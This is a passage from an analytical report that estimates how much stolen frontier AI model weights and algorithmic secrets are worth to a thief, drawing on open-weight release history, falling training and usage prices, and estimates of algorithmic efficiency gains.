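Later open releases vary widely in how much of the training recipe they disclose. They usually include the weights but few details of training, which is enough for people who want a working model. By March 2025 people had downloaded Llama models more than a billion times, according to Meta's *Open Source* (2025), although this counts downloads, not users. Such a release is sometimes enough for a rival developer too. For instance, DeepSeek could base its small reasoning models on Alibaba's Qwen instead of building them from scratch.

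DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, each with its weights and a detailed technical report, but without the training data. Perplexity, an American search company, used the weights to fine-tune R1 and remove much of its Chinese political censorship, which Scott Logic notes would have been impossible with a closed model. Other developers could use DeepSeek's methods, including multi-head latent attention, a network design that reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same question against each other. A developer can try GRPO on an existing model, but a new network design normally has to wait for the next model. Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for that model's training run, compared with the single day Willison needed to get LLaMA running. Baidu gave up its commitment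 to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a reason.

Investors seem to have reacted mainly to DeepSeek's training methods. Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in one day after R1 came out, which Scott Logic attributes to sudden doubts that leading models would stay so expensive to build. But the widely quoted cost of about $5 million covered only one training run, and DeepSeek was not short of chips or money. The fall was also short-lived, so it reflects investors' alarm more than the value of DeepSeek's methods.

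The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, went furthest with its OLMo series of models, publishing the data and training code alongside the weights. There is little sign that this has produced many strong competitors, as it should have if recipes were enough by themselves. Small groups have no reason to pay for the training again when they can download the resulting model. Leading companies can afford it but already have recipes that produce better models. Researchers who want to change one part of the recipe and see what happens benefit most. OLMo is weak evidence about the value of a frontier recipe, because its own recipe is for models well behind the frontier.

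### How far this carries over to theft

A thief would miss much of what made LLaMA so useful. Gerganov, Wang and the Vicuna group all published their work, so others could build on each improvement. A government or company that keeps a stolen model secret has to do that work with its own staff. It can still use public tools such as llama.cpp, but only to the extent that the stolen model resembles the ones those tools support. It also has no paper describing the model unless it stole the documents too.

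It also mattered whether people could use the model legally. Willison expected LLaMA to remain mostly a demonstration unless Meta relaxed the licence, and Meta's billion downloads came after it did. A business that wants to sell a product openly would therefore get much less from stolen weights than from published ones, though an intelligence service wouldn't care about the licence.

Of the leak's effects, the hobbyists' gains are the least likely to happen again, because they depended on LLaMA being small. Willison pointed out that even someone who obtained GPT-3 would have needed several chips costing at least $8,000 each to run it, and current frontier models are much larger. If one leaked today, the main beneficiaries would be organisations with the hardware to run it.

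Open releases may also understate what stolen weights are worth, because developers choose what to publish. Open models usually trail the frontier, and a thief would most want the weights that developers have decided not to share. Meta made its money from advertising and lost little by giving Llama away, but it became less willing to do so as it spent more on its models. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that Meta's next model would reportedly be closed, with open versions "eventually", and that Alibaba was also leaning towards closed releases.

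Judging secrets by what happens when developers publish them has a similar problem. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a rival has 10, and both use the same algorithms. If a technique that doubles efficiency is published, they have 200 and 20 units of effective compute, and the leader is still ten times ahead. If the leader keeps the technique secret, it has 200 units to the rival's 10. Stealing the technique would then cut the leader's advantage from twentyfold to tenfold.

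## How quickly do stolen weights lose their value?

A stolen model stays as capable as it was on the day of the theft, but it loses value as other ways of getting the same abilities become cheaper. Instead of stealing a model, someone could train an equivalent one, pay a company to use one, or wait for a developer to release one that anybody can download. How quickly the stolen weights lose value therefore depends on how fast training costs and usage prices fall, and how soon a free equivalent is released.

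The weights are worth no more to a thief than the cost of the cheapest of these alternatives. Suppose training an equally good model would cost $200 million, but the thief only wants answers that a company would sell for $10 million. The weights are then worth less than $10 million, since the thief also has to pay for the chips to run them. If an equally good open-weight model comes out, they are worth almost nothing. The weights therefore lose most of their value once any one of these alternatives becomes cheap, provided the thief can actually use it. An intelligence service, for example, might refuse to send secret documents to a foreign company at any price, but could run a downloaded model on its own computers.

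### The cost of training an equivalent model

Ord's figure of about fourfold a year for the fall in training costs comes from Epoch AI's 2024 data and reflects both better algorithms and better chips. If the value of the weights falls at the same rate, then

V(t) = V₀ × r<sup>−t</sup>

Here V₀ is the value on the day of the theft, t is the number of years since the theft, and r is the factor by which the value falls each year. The half-life of the value is ln 2 / ln r years. With r = 4 it is six months, so a model that would cost $200 million to replace today would cost $100 million in six months and $50 million in a year.

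Rivals may be able to replace a model with less compute than a fourfold yearly saving would imply. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, an eleventh as many. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale. At the fourfold rate, the compute needed would have only about halved in that time.

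This comparison covers only one pair of models, and Epoch AI calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. But Moonshot is one of the companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, and distillation could explain part of the difference. If distillation cuts the compute a rival needs by a factor of four, it immediately saves as much as a year of Ord's trend. When rivals can use a model and learn from it, the compute needed to match it probably falls faster than fourfold a year.

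### The price of using a model

The price of using AI at a given level of performance seems to fall faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, halving about every 3.2 months. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on the science test GPQA for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

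The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest at the start, by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up. A constant r therefore overstates what a newly stolen model is worth after a few months.

Other methods give slower rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a fall of only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach a score, whereas Zhu estimated how list prices across the market related to capability. Companies rarely changed a model's price after release. Half of the fall that Zhu measured came in two months, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1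 and GPT-5 mini appeared, and there was no fall between January and July 2026.

| What falls | Fall per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training an equivalent model (Ord) | 4-fold | 6 months |
| Cost of a given score, average (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| The same, when a model first reaches the score | 75-fold | 1.9 months |
| The same, two years later | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |
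| List price at a given capability (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

A thief would compare the stolen model with the cheapest one that could do the same job, so Roodman and Bye's method is more relevant here. It is less reliable for long, open-ended work, which benchmarks measure poorly. After accounting for quality, Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, although the data for that test left out most of the cheapest models.

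### Why cheaper use doesn't mean a cheaper replacement

The price of using a model can fall even when models get no cheaper to build. A company may accept a smaller profit, or sell at a loss to win customers. It may also spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run, as Meta did with LLaMA. The 13-fold figure is therefore relevant to a thief who wants the model's outputs, while the cost of training is more relevant to a rival that wants to avoid paying for a training run.

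A stolen model eventually costs more to run than a newer one costs to use, even though the thief paid nothing to train it. Suppose someone had stolen the OpenAI model of January 2025 and could run it for a tenth of the developer's price, or 3 cents a question. Eighteen months later, each answer would have cost 75 times as much as an equally good answer from GPT-5.6 Luna. Cheaper chips would have lowered the thief's costs a little, but Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score was falling six times faster than the price of compute.

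### The wait for a free substitute

Epoch AI's latest general estimate, from May 2026, is that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. Its estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Requiring the open model to have a higher score increases the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, or about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the frontier.

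The four- and six-month figures leave out the time a model spends at the frontier, but a thief would count from the day of the theft. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a score of 150.0, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with 151.6. Someone who had stolen GPT-5 on its release day could therefore have had up to eight months before an open-weight model beat its score.

The lag also depends on the ability being measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and about seven months for a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photos. The British government's AI safety institute estimated the hacking lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index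 and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single figure for the gap doesn't show which abilities open models have matched. In everyday conversation, the difference between open and closed models can be small. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute at Stanford University, lists ratings based on votes by people who compared pairs of answers. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points and DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, had 1,424. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the Anthropic model's answer about 61% of the time. A thief who wanted an ordinary chatbot would have gained little over downloading an open model for free, but one who wanted a hacking tool could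 have stayed ahead of open models for about half a year.

Epoch AI thinks its general estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and because developers do not release all of their best models. It also found in 2025 that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. By then, a thief with little hardware could run a comparable free model on a gaming computer instead of a stolen one that needed a rack of expensive chips.

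### A worked example

Suppose a thief steals a newly released model that would cost $200 million to train again. Each month, the thief wants work that would cost $10 million to buy from the developer at the prices charged on the day of the theft. Running the stolen copy costs $2 million a month. Each year, training costs fall fourfold and the price of use falls 13-fold.

| Months after theft | Cost of training an equivalent | Market price of a month's work | Thief's saving that month |
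|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | $10 million | $8 million |
| 3 | $141 million | $5.3 million | $3.3 million |
| 6 | $100 million | $2.8 million | $0.8 million |
| 12 | $50 million | $0.8 million | none |
| 24 | $12.5 million | $0.06 million | none |

The saving lasts about seven and a half months and totals roughly $22 million. That is the most this thief should spend on the theft, although training an equivalent model would have cost nine times as much. Nearly three quarters of the saving comes in the first three months, so a thief who needs that long to get the model running loses most of it.

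A free substitute that arrives in month eight makes no difference here, because paid access is already cheaper than running the stolen copy by then. It matters more if prices fall slowly. At Zhu's rate, the saving would last more than three years and total about $112 million, but a free model in month eight would end it at about $52 million. A free model also matters to a thief who cannot buy access. If the work is worth $10 million a month, the stolen copy would yield $64 million after running costs in the eight months before the thief could download an equally good model.

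### Weights that keep their value longer

An unreleased model that is ahead of anything public has no market price to fall and no free substitute. If an equivalent first goes on sale d years after the theft, the formula for the price of use becomes

V(t) = V₀ × r<sup>−(t − d)</sup>

for t greater than d, and the value stays at V₀ until then. If d is half a year, the weights keep their full value for six months. With r = 13, a model that was on sale from the start would have lost 72% by that time.

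While a model is kept secret, other developers can still train an equivalent, but they cannot distil it and may not know that its abilities are possible. Epoch AI suggests that labs put more effort into a breakthrough once they see that someone has managed it. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs followed with their own within months, and some used several times less training compute.

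A dangerous ability can also outlast a model's commercial value. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous after a better model came out. The falling price of paid access matters little here, because companies try to block requests for this kind of help. An open-weight model with the same ability would reduce the value of the theft, though not the danger, because anyone could download it and remove its safeguards.

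Open-weight models already have some of the hacking abilities that could make stolen weights valuable. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack. An older model's hacking skills may also become less useful as defenders use newer models to find and fix the same flaws. Biological abilities could stay dangerous for longer, because defenders cannot protect people from a new disease as quickly as they can update a browser.

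Stolen weights can remain useful as a teacher, or as a base for further training, for as long as they are better than what the thief already has. If the thief's own models were 20 points behind the stolen one on Epoch AI's index and improved by 14 points a year, they would take about 17 months to catch up, and the stolen model could help throughout that time. But an open-weight model can also serve as a teacher, so the stolen model adds little once a free one is as good. The thief's models retain what they have already learned from the stolen one, so an early theft can still benefit the thief after the weights themselves are no longer useful.

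### If developers keep their best models private

If developers always kept a new model to themselves for six months, a thief who took it on its first day would have six extra months before it lost its value. If the gap between internal and public models grew to a year, the extra time would double, and stealing an internal model would become more attractive. Nobody outside the companies can measure this gap well, because Epoch AI's index covers only models with enough public test results.

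If developers stopped releasing their best models, the models already on sale could also lose value more slowly, because fewer new models would undercut them and rivals would have weaker models to distil. But one developer cannot cause this alone, because the price starts to fall as soon as any competitor sells an equally good model. In Stanford HAI's ratings from March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were all within 25 points of one another. If only one of them stopped releasing its best models, the other three would probably keep prices falling.

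The wait for a free substitute may also grow because Chinese companies, which make many of the strongest open-weight models, have trouble getting chips under American export controls, while American companies are building much larger data centres. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the gap between the two countries was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, and Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that it may be widening. A longer wait would make stolen weights more valuable, especially to thieves who cannot buy access, since a free model is often their only alternative.

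## How much computing power is an algorithmic secret worth?

Nobody openly sells the know-how behind a frontier model, so a stolen secret has no market price. Researchers usually express its value as a compute multiplier.

### Measuring a multiplier

The direct way to measure a technique's value is to train models with and without it and compare how much compute they need to reach the same performance.

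The usual measure of performance here is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that has read "I really like" and has to predict "chocolate". The loss is

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all n tokens. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 25% would have a loss of 1.39. Another name for this loss is log-perplexity.

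*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used this method on small models, changing one component at a time and measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes had a multiplier below 2. Multiplying the results together suggested that the full set would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but models trained with all of the changes were only 7.9 times as efficient. So a thief who found a list of techniques and their multipliers could not calculate the value of the whole list by multiplying them. Some of the techniques would also overlap with ones the thief already uses.

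Outsiders cannot run such experiments on techniques they don't know about, and almost nobody can afford to run them at frontier scale. Researchers can instead collect a large number of published models and estimate how much less compute the later ones needed for the same performance. The estimate covers every kind of improvement, including better data, but doesn't show which technique was responsible.

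### How fast algorithms improve

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024). Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, for a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Compute and efficiency rose together over that period, which makes their effects hard to separate. Whitfill (2025), cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argues that correcting for this could make the total about ten times smaller.

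*The Price of Progress* found a similar rate, about threefold a year, in open models after adjusting for falling hardware prices. But Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this figure concerns the cost of running models. Byrnes thinks it mostly reflects developers distilling ever better large models into small ones, which would make it a poor guide to the value of a training secret.

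Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. He wrote that frontier companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10. Byrnes objects that a fourfold yearly gain would compound to about 16,000-fold in seven years, and suspects that Amodei counted some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that the share of their computing power it uses drops from 60% to 40%, because the larger cluster is harder to run. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%. Anyone who counts this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and also counts all the new chips, has counted the same compute twice.

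Byrnes has never trained a language model and admits that he feels odd correcting Amodei. The objection is reasonable for a long-term trend, but it doesn't make the engineers' work less worth stealing, because a rival whose large cluster was stuck at 40% would gain the full 1.5-fold from their code.

Estimates based on small models are lower. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's public model recipes with each year's public datasets, from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better recipes. If the two multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 for about $73 of training instead of $43,000. Byrnes attributes about sixfold of that 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware, which leaves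 about 100-fold in seven years, also 1.9-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given performance, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | The same, rebuilt from individual techniques | 2.1-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models, without hardware gains | 3-fold |
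| Amodei | Informed guess for 2025 | 4-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small models, public recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |

Threefold a year is a reasonable estimate for frontier developers, though the figure could easily be twofold or fourfold. In Patel and Han's experiments, a thief who took the 2025 recipe but kept using the 2019 data would have got less than a tenth of the total multiplier. They warn that careful data selection may matter less for very large models, which have room to also learn from poorer text.

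### Larger gains at larger scale

Some techniques save about the same proportion of compute in every training run, while others save more as runs get bigger. A simple way to describe both is

f(C) = k × C<sup>s</sup>

where f(C) is the multiplier at scale C, and k and s are constants for the technique. If s is 0, the multiplier is always the same. If s is 0.2, ten times more compute raises the multiplier by a factor of 1.6, and a million times more compute raises it by a factor of 16.

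*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and data. In the paper's experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. For a typical large training run of 2023, the switch to the Transformer is projected to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction by a factor of 3.7. All the other improvements included in the paper's estimate contributed a further factor of only 2.6.

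The two techniques together give a 1,309-fold gain, out of a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the paper compares their logarithms, and by that measure the two techniques account for 88% of the total (ln 1,309 / ln 3,360). The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the projection spans several orders of magnitude of compute, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The two techniques still made up most of the gain when the difference in slope was up to 25% larger or smaller.

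These two techniques have been public for years. A developer gets more out of the Transformer each time it buys more chips, and this gain appears in historical trends as algorithmic progress even if nobody has discovered anything. The paper shows that measured progress depends heavily on which older model is used for comparison. For a series of ever larger Transformers with a routing design like Instella-MoE's, efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with the LSTM, but doesn't rise at all compared with a plain Transformer after the initial twofold gain. Every serious rival already uses Transformers, so the comparison with the plain Transformer is much more relevant to theft.

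*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) attributes perhaps 99% of past gains to techniques that need a lot of compute to show their benefits. One example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. It seemed to offer little when researchers tried it on small models in 2019, but became important as models grew. By contrast, three techniques that work at any size gave a combined multiplier of about 3.5 when Josephson's team tested them on a model with 165 million parameters.

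Tom Davidson, who researches AI progress, objects that developers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford a full-scale run. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which is enough to reveal many of these effects.

A more basic weakness of the 99% figure is that it depends largely on a single discovery, since nearly all of the techniques behind it are the Transformer and its variants. Josephson also defines these techniques as ones that offer little or no benefit at small scale, but the Transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny models. Josephson's team tested only one size of model, held the data fixed and left out post-training.

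Scale still affects what a secret is worth. A technique that helps mainly in larger runs is hard for a poorer rival to find independently, because it looks unimpressive in the small experiments that rival can run. Some of the most useful knowledge has no sensible multiplier. Patel and Han argue that the main benefit of research on model design has been to make very large runs possible, by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. If a rival's largest run keeps failing, a fix is worth as much to it as the part of the cluster it couldn't otherwise use, and experiments on small models wouldn't show that.

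### The 2026 pretraining losses

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the decision to publish took some thought because the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for the evaluation organisation METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity is e<sup>loss</sup>, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after.

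Algorithms may not have improved seven times as fast, because OpenAI's chart leaves out how much compute each model took, as Raschka notes. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused compute took effect at about the same time. That explanation fits the timing. If it is right, the average rate over several years is a better guide than the rate since February.

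It would also affect how much a thief could gain. A company that can't yet use its latest ideas in a large model may accumulate two years of them, and someone who stole them all just before the company could use them would get far more than one would expect from its released models. But rivals would have been doing their own research during those two years, and may have found many of the same ideas.

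The curve could also be partly a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Toby Ord has raised this concern, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens. The post says this is unlikely to explain the curve's shape.

A multiplier based on pretraining loss alone would leave out a large part of what a thief might want. The same blog observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all of the progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimated that when the loss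 of the underlying model stayed the same, open-weight reasoning models still improved about half as fast as the open-weight frontier.

Anthropic published its own loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which notes that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because differences in data and in the way models divide up text also affect the loss. If two developers measured loss on the same text in a comparable way and plotted it against training compute, the horizontal distance between their curves would show how much more compute one of them needed to reach the same loss. This would come close to directly measuring the value of a training secret, but no pair of leading developers has published such a comparison.

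### Only what rivals lack counts

A secret's value depends only on the part of the leader's knowledge that a rival does not have, so yearly progress across the whole field does not measure it. If every developer becomes three times as efficient in a year, none of them has gained on the others.

Suppose the leader's algorithms improve by a factor of g each year. After t years, their efficiency is

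A<sub>leader</sub> = A₀ × g<sup>t</sup>

where A₀ is the efficiency at the start. If a rival's algorithms are L years behind, they are as good as the leader's were L years ago:

A<sub>rival</sub> = A₀ × g<sup>t − L</sup>

Dividing one by the other gives the private multiplier:

M = g<sup>L</sup>

This is how many times more compute the rival needs to match the leader. It is also the largest factor by which the rival's effective compute could rise if it stole everything and could use all of it.

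| Yearly gain (g) | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 1-year lead | Lead worth 10-fold | Lead worth 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| 3-fold | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 4-fold | 1.6 | 2 | 4 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2.2 | 3.2 | 10 | 1 year | 2 years |

The last row is well above every estimate for past years and covers the possibility that progress speeds up. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a six-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much computing power. A rival with 50,000 chips would gain the equivalent of about 37,000 more, and a training run that would have cost it $200 million would cost about $115 million. A six-month lead would be equivalent to ten times as much computing power only if algorithms improved a hundredfold a year.

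The formula assumes that everything the leader learned during those L years is still secret. Some of it will have been published, and rivals will have rediscovered some of the rest. If only half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) is still private, a six-month lead at threefold a year is equivalent to 1.3 times as much computing power instead of 1.7 times.

Two developers can also differ in efficiency for reasons unrelated to secrecy. According to Josephson, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek needed less computing power partly because it used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Other developers had published that idea long before, so Meta could have used it without stealing anything.

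The harder problem is that nobody can observe L. Epoch AI's four-month figure measures how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed models in capability. Open-weight developers usually have less compute, so their algorithms could be less than four months behind. But many of them improve their models by distillation, which could hide a larger gap in algorithms.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares working at a frontier company with owning a crystal ball that shows what outsiders will know some months from now. Shlegeris guesses that the job is as useful as seeing 2.5 months ahead, and got similar answers from company employees. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 2.5-month lead would be worth about a 1.26-fold increase in computing power.

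That conversion needs a lot of caution, because the estimate concerns information that helps make AI safe, such as how companies train a model's character and respond when it misbehaves. Shlegeris considers algorithms and architecture the least important inside knowledge for that purpose, but they are what a competitor would want. Shlegeris is also unusually well informed for an outsider and regularly hears what is going on inside the companies.

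The essay's examples are more useful here than its headline figure. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the Chinchilla results before DeepMind published them, so several rivals shared this very valuable secret for a time. But OpenAI kept the method behind o1 to itself for about ten months. Shlegeris still doubts that companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models stay close to the frontier with less compute and worse data, but concedes in a footnote that distillation makes the gap look smaller than it is.

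### Is a secret worth 10 to 100 times more compute?

Aschenbrenner's claim in *Situational Awareness* was much bolder. He took the baseline gain in algorithmic efficiency to be half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, which is close to the other estimates. At that rate, a two-year lead gives a tenfold advantage and a four-year lead gives a hundredfold advantage. He expected American developers to be years ahead by default because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, and he thought other kinds of algorithmic improvement would add to the total.

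The arithmetic works if the lead is long enough, but at the same rate, a lead of four to six months multiplies effective compute by only 1.5 to 1.8. Aschenbrenner compared algorithmic secrets with American export controls, which he thought might triple the cost of compute for Chinese developers. By his figures, offsetting that increase would take nearly a year's worth of secrets.

The secrets may once have been worth a lot, even if the lead is short today. Aschenbrenner's figure was for secrets that American developers managed to protect, but he predicted that they would fail and that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. If he was right, those leaks would have shortened the lead, and so would distillation. A thief's gain today depends on the remaining lead, which seems to be far less than a tenfold increase in computing power for most of what a frontier company knows.

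Aschenbrenner also made an argument that doesn't depend on the yearly rate. Developers were running out of text to train on, and he thought that beyond this "data wall" no amount of compute would produce a better model with existing methods. Companies were looking for a new approach, similar to the self-play that let AlphaGo improve beyond its human examples. If only one side finds such an approach, the other can't make up for it with more chips, so the multiplier has no finite value.

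The arrival of reasoning models is the closest thing to a test of the formula. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although the models cost much more to run. OpenAI had the method for about ten months before it released o1. With g = 3, the formula equates a ten-month lead with a 2.5-fold increase in compute, so this secret was worth about four times as much as the formula predicts.

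That is good evidence for the lower end of Aschenbrenner's range. The yearly rate averages many small improvements and a few large ones, so a thief who steals a large one before its release can gain far more than the average. But reasoning models don't show that compute had become useless. Ho and Berg's figure is large but finite, and several other companies had their own reasoning models within months of o1. Pretraining also started to improve again in 2026, so the data wall was not permanent, although new ways of producing training data may be part of the reason.

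### Differences between companies

Mertens and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to measure the companies' advantages directly. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

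Here y is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute, estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures any lasting advantage of one company, which the study calls its "secret sauce". The remainder is whatever is specific to a single model.

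The result for β was 0.79. A developer's effect can be converted into a compute multiplier with

M = 10<sup>effect / β</sup>

so an effect of 0.79 would be worth ten times more compute. By this measure, shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last of the study's three periods. The next table gives the effects for seven companies relative to small developers, with the multipliers they imply.

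| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60.5 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

The study treats the 61-fold figure as evidence about efficient small models. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the standard error is almost as large as the effect, so the data can't rule out that they were no more efficient than a small developer. OpenAI's estimated multiplier is about 4.6 times DeepSeek's, which would correspond to a lead of about 1.4 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, but the errors are large enough that the true difference could be zero.

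The study's figure of 80–90% for compute's share at the frontier comes from comparing Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute, and compute explained 88% of its score, compared with 77% for Llama 2 70B. Efficiency mattered much more far from the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to score about 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally to that drop.

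A tenfold multiplier from stolen secrets would do as much for a rival as ten times as many chips, even though the 80–90% figure can make secrets seem worth little at the frontier. That figure describes how the best models improved while compute grew 5,000-fold, and even a tenfold multiplier looks modest next to that growth. A rival deciding whether to steal the secrets is choosing how to use the chips it already has.

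Models from the same company also varied widely in efficiency. After allowing for compute, developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, and 186 times as efficient on a test of difficult mathematics. The study gives experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as possible reasons. Some of the spread is probably noise, but it suggests that some of a company's recipes would be worth more to a thief than others.

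The "secret sauce" in this study includes good datasets, skilled engineers and the use of stronger models as teachers, so it is broader than what a thief could copy from documents. A small model trained on a teacher's output looks very efficient because the formula for C leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. That could inflate the multipliers of companies that specialise in small models.

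Some of the compute figures for large closed models, which matter most for frontier secrets, are outside estimates. Leaving out the models whose figures relied on one website's estimates didn't change the overall pattern. Of the 809 models, 770 derive from just 211 base models, so they are not all separate training runs. Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use when answering. With those models included, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, but still more than any other factor.

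## Do algorithmic secrets keep their value from one model generation to the next?

A compute multiplier measures a secret's value at one point in time. How long that value lasts depends on whether developers keep using the technique and whether rivals learn it. Nearly every developer still uses the Transformer, for example, but knowing about it has given nobody an advantage since Google published it in 2017.

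Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include both conditions in what they call an insight's shelf life. They expect some insights to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

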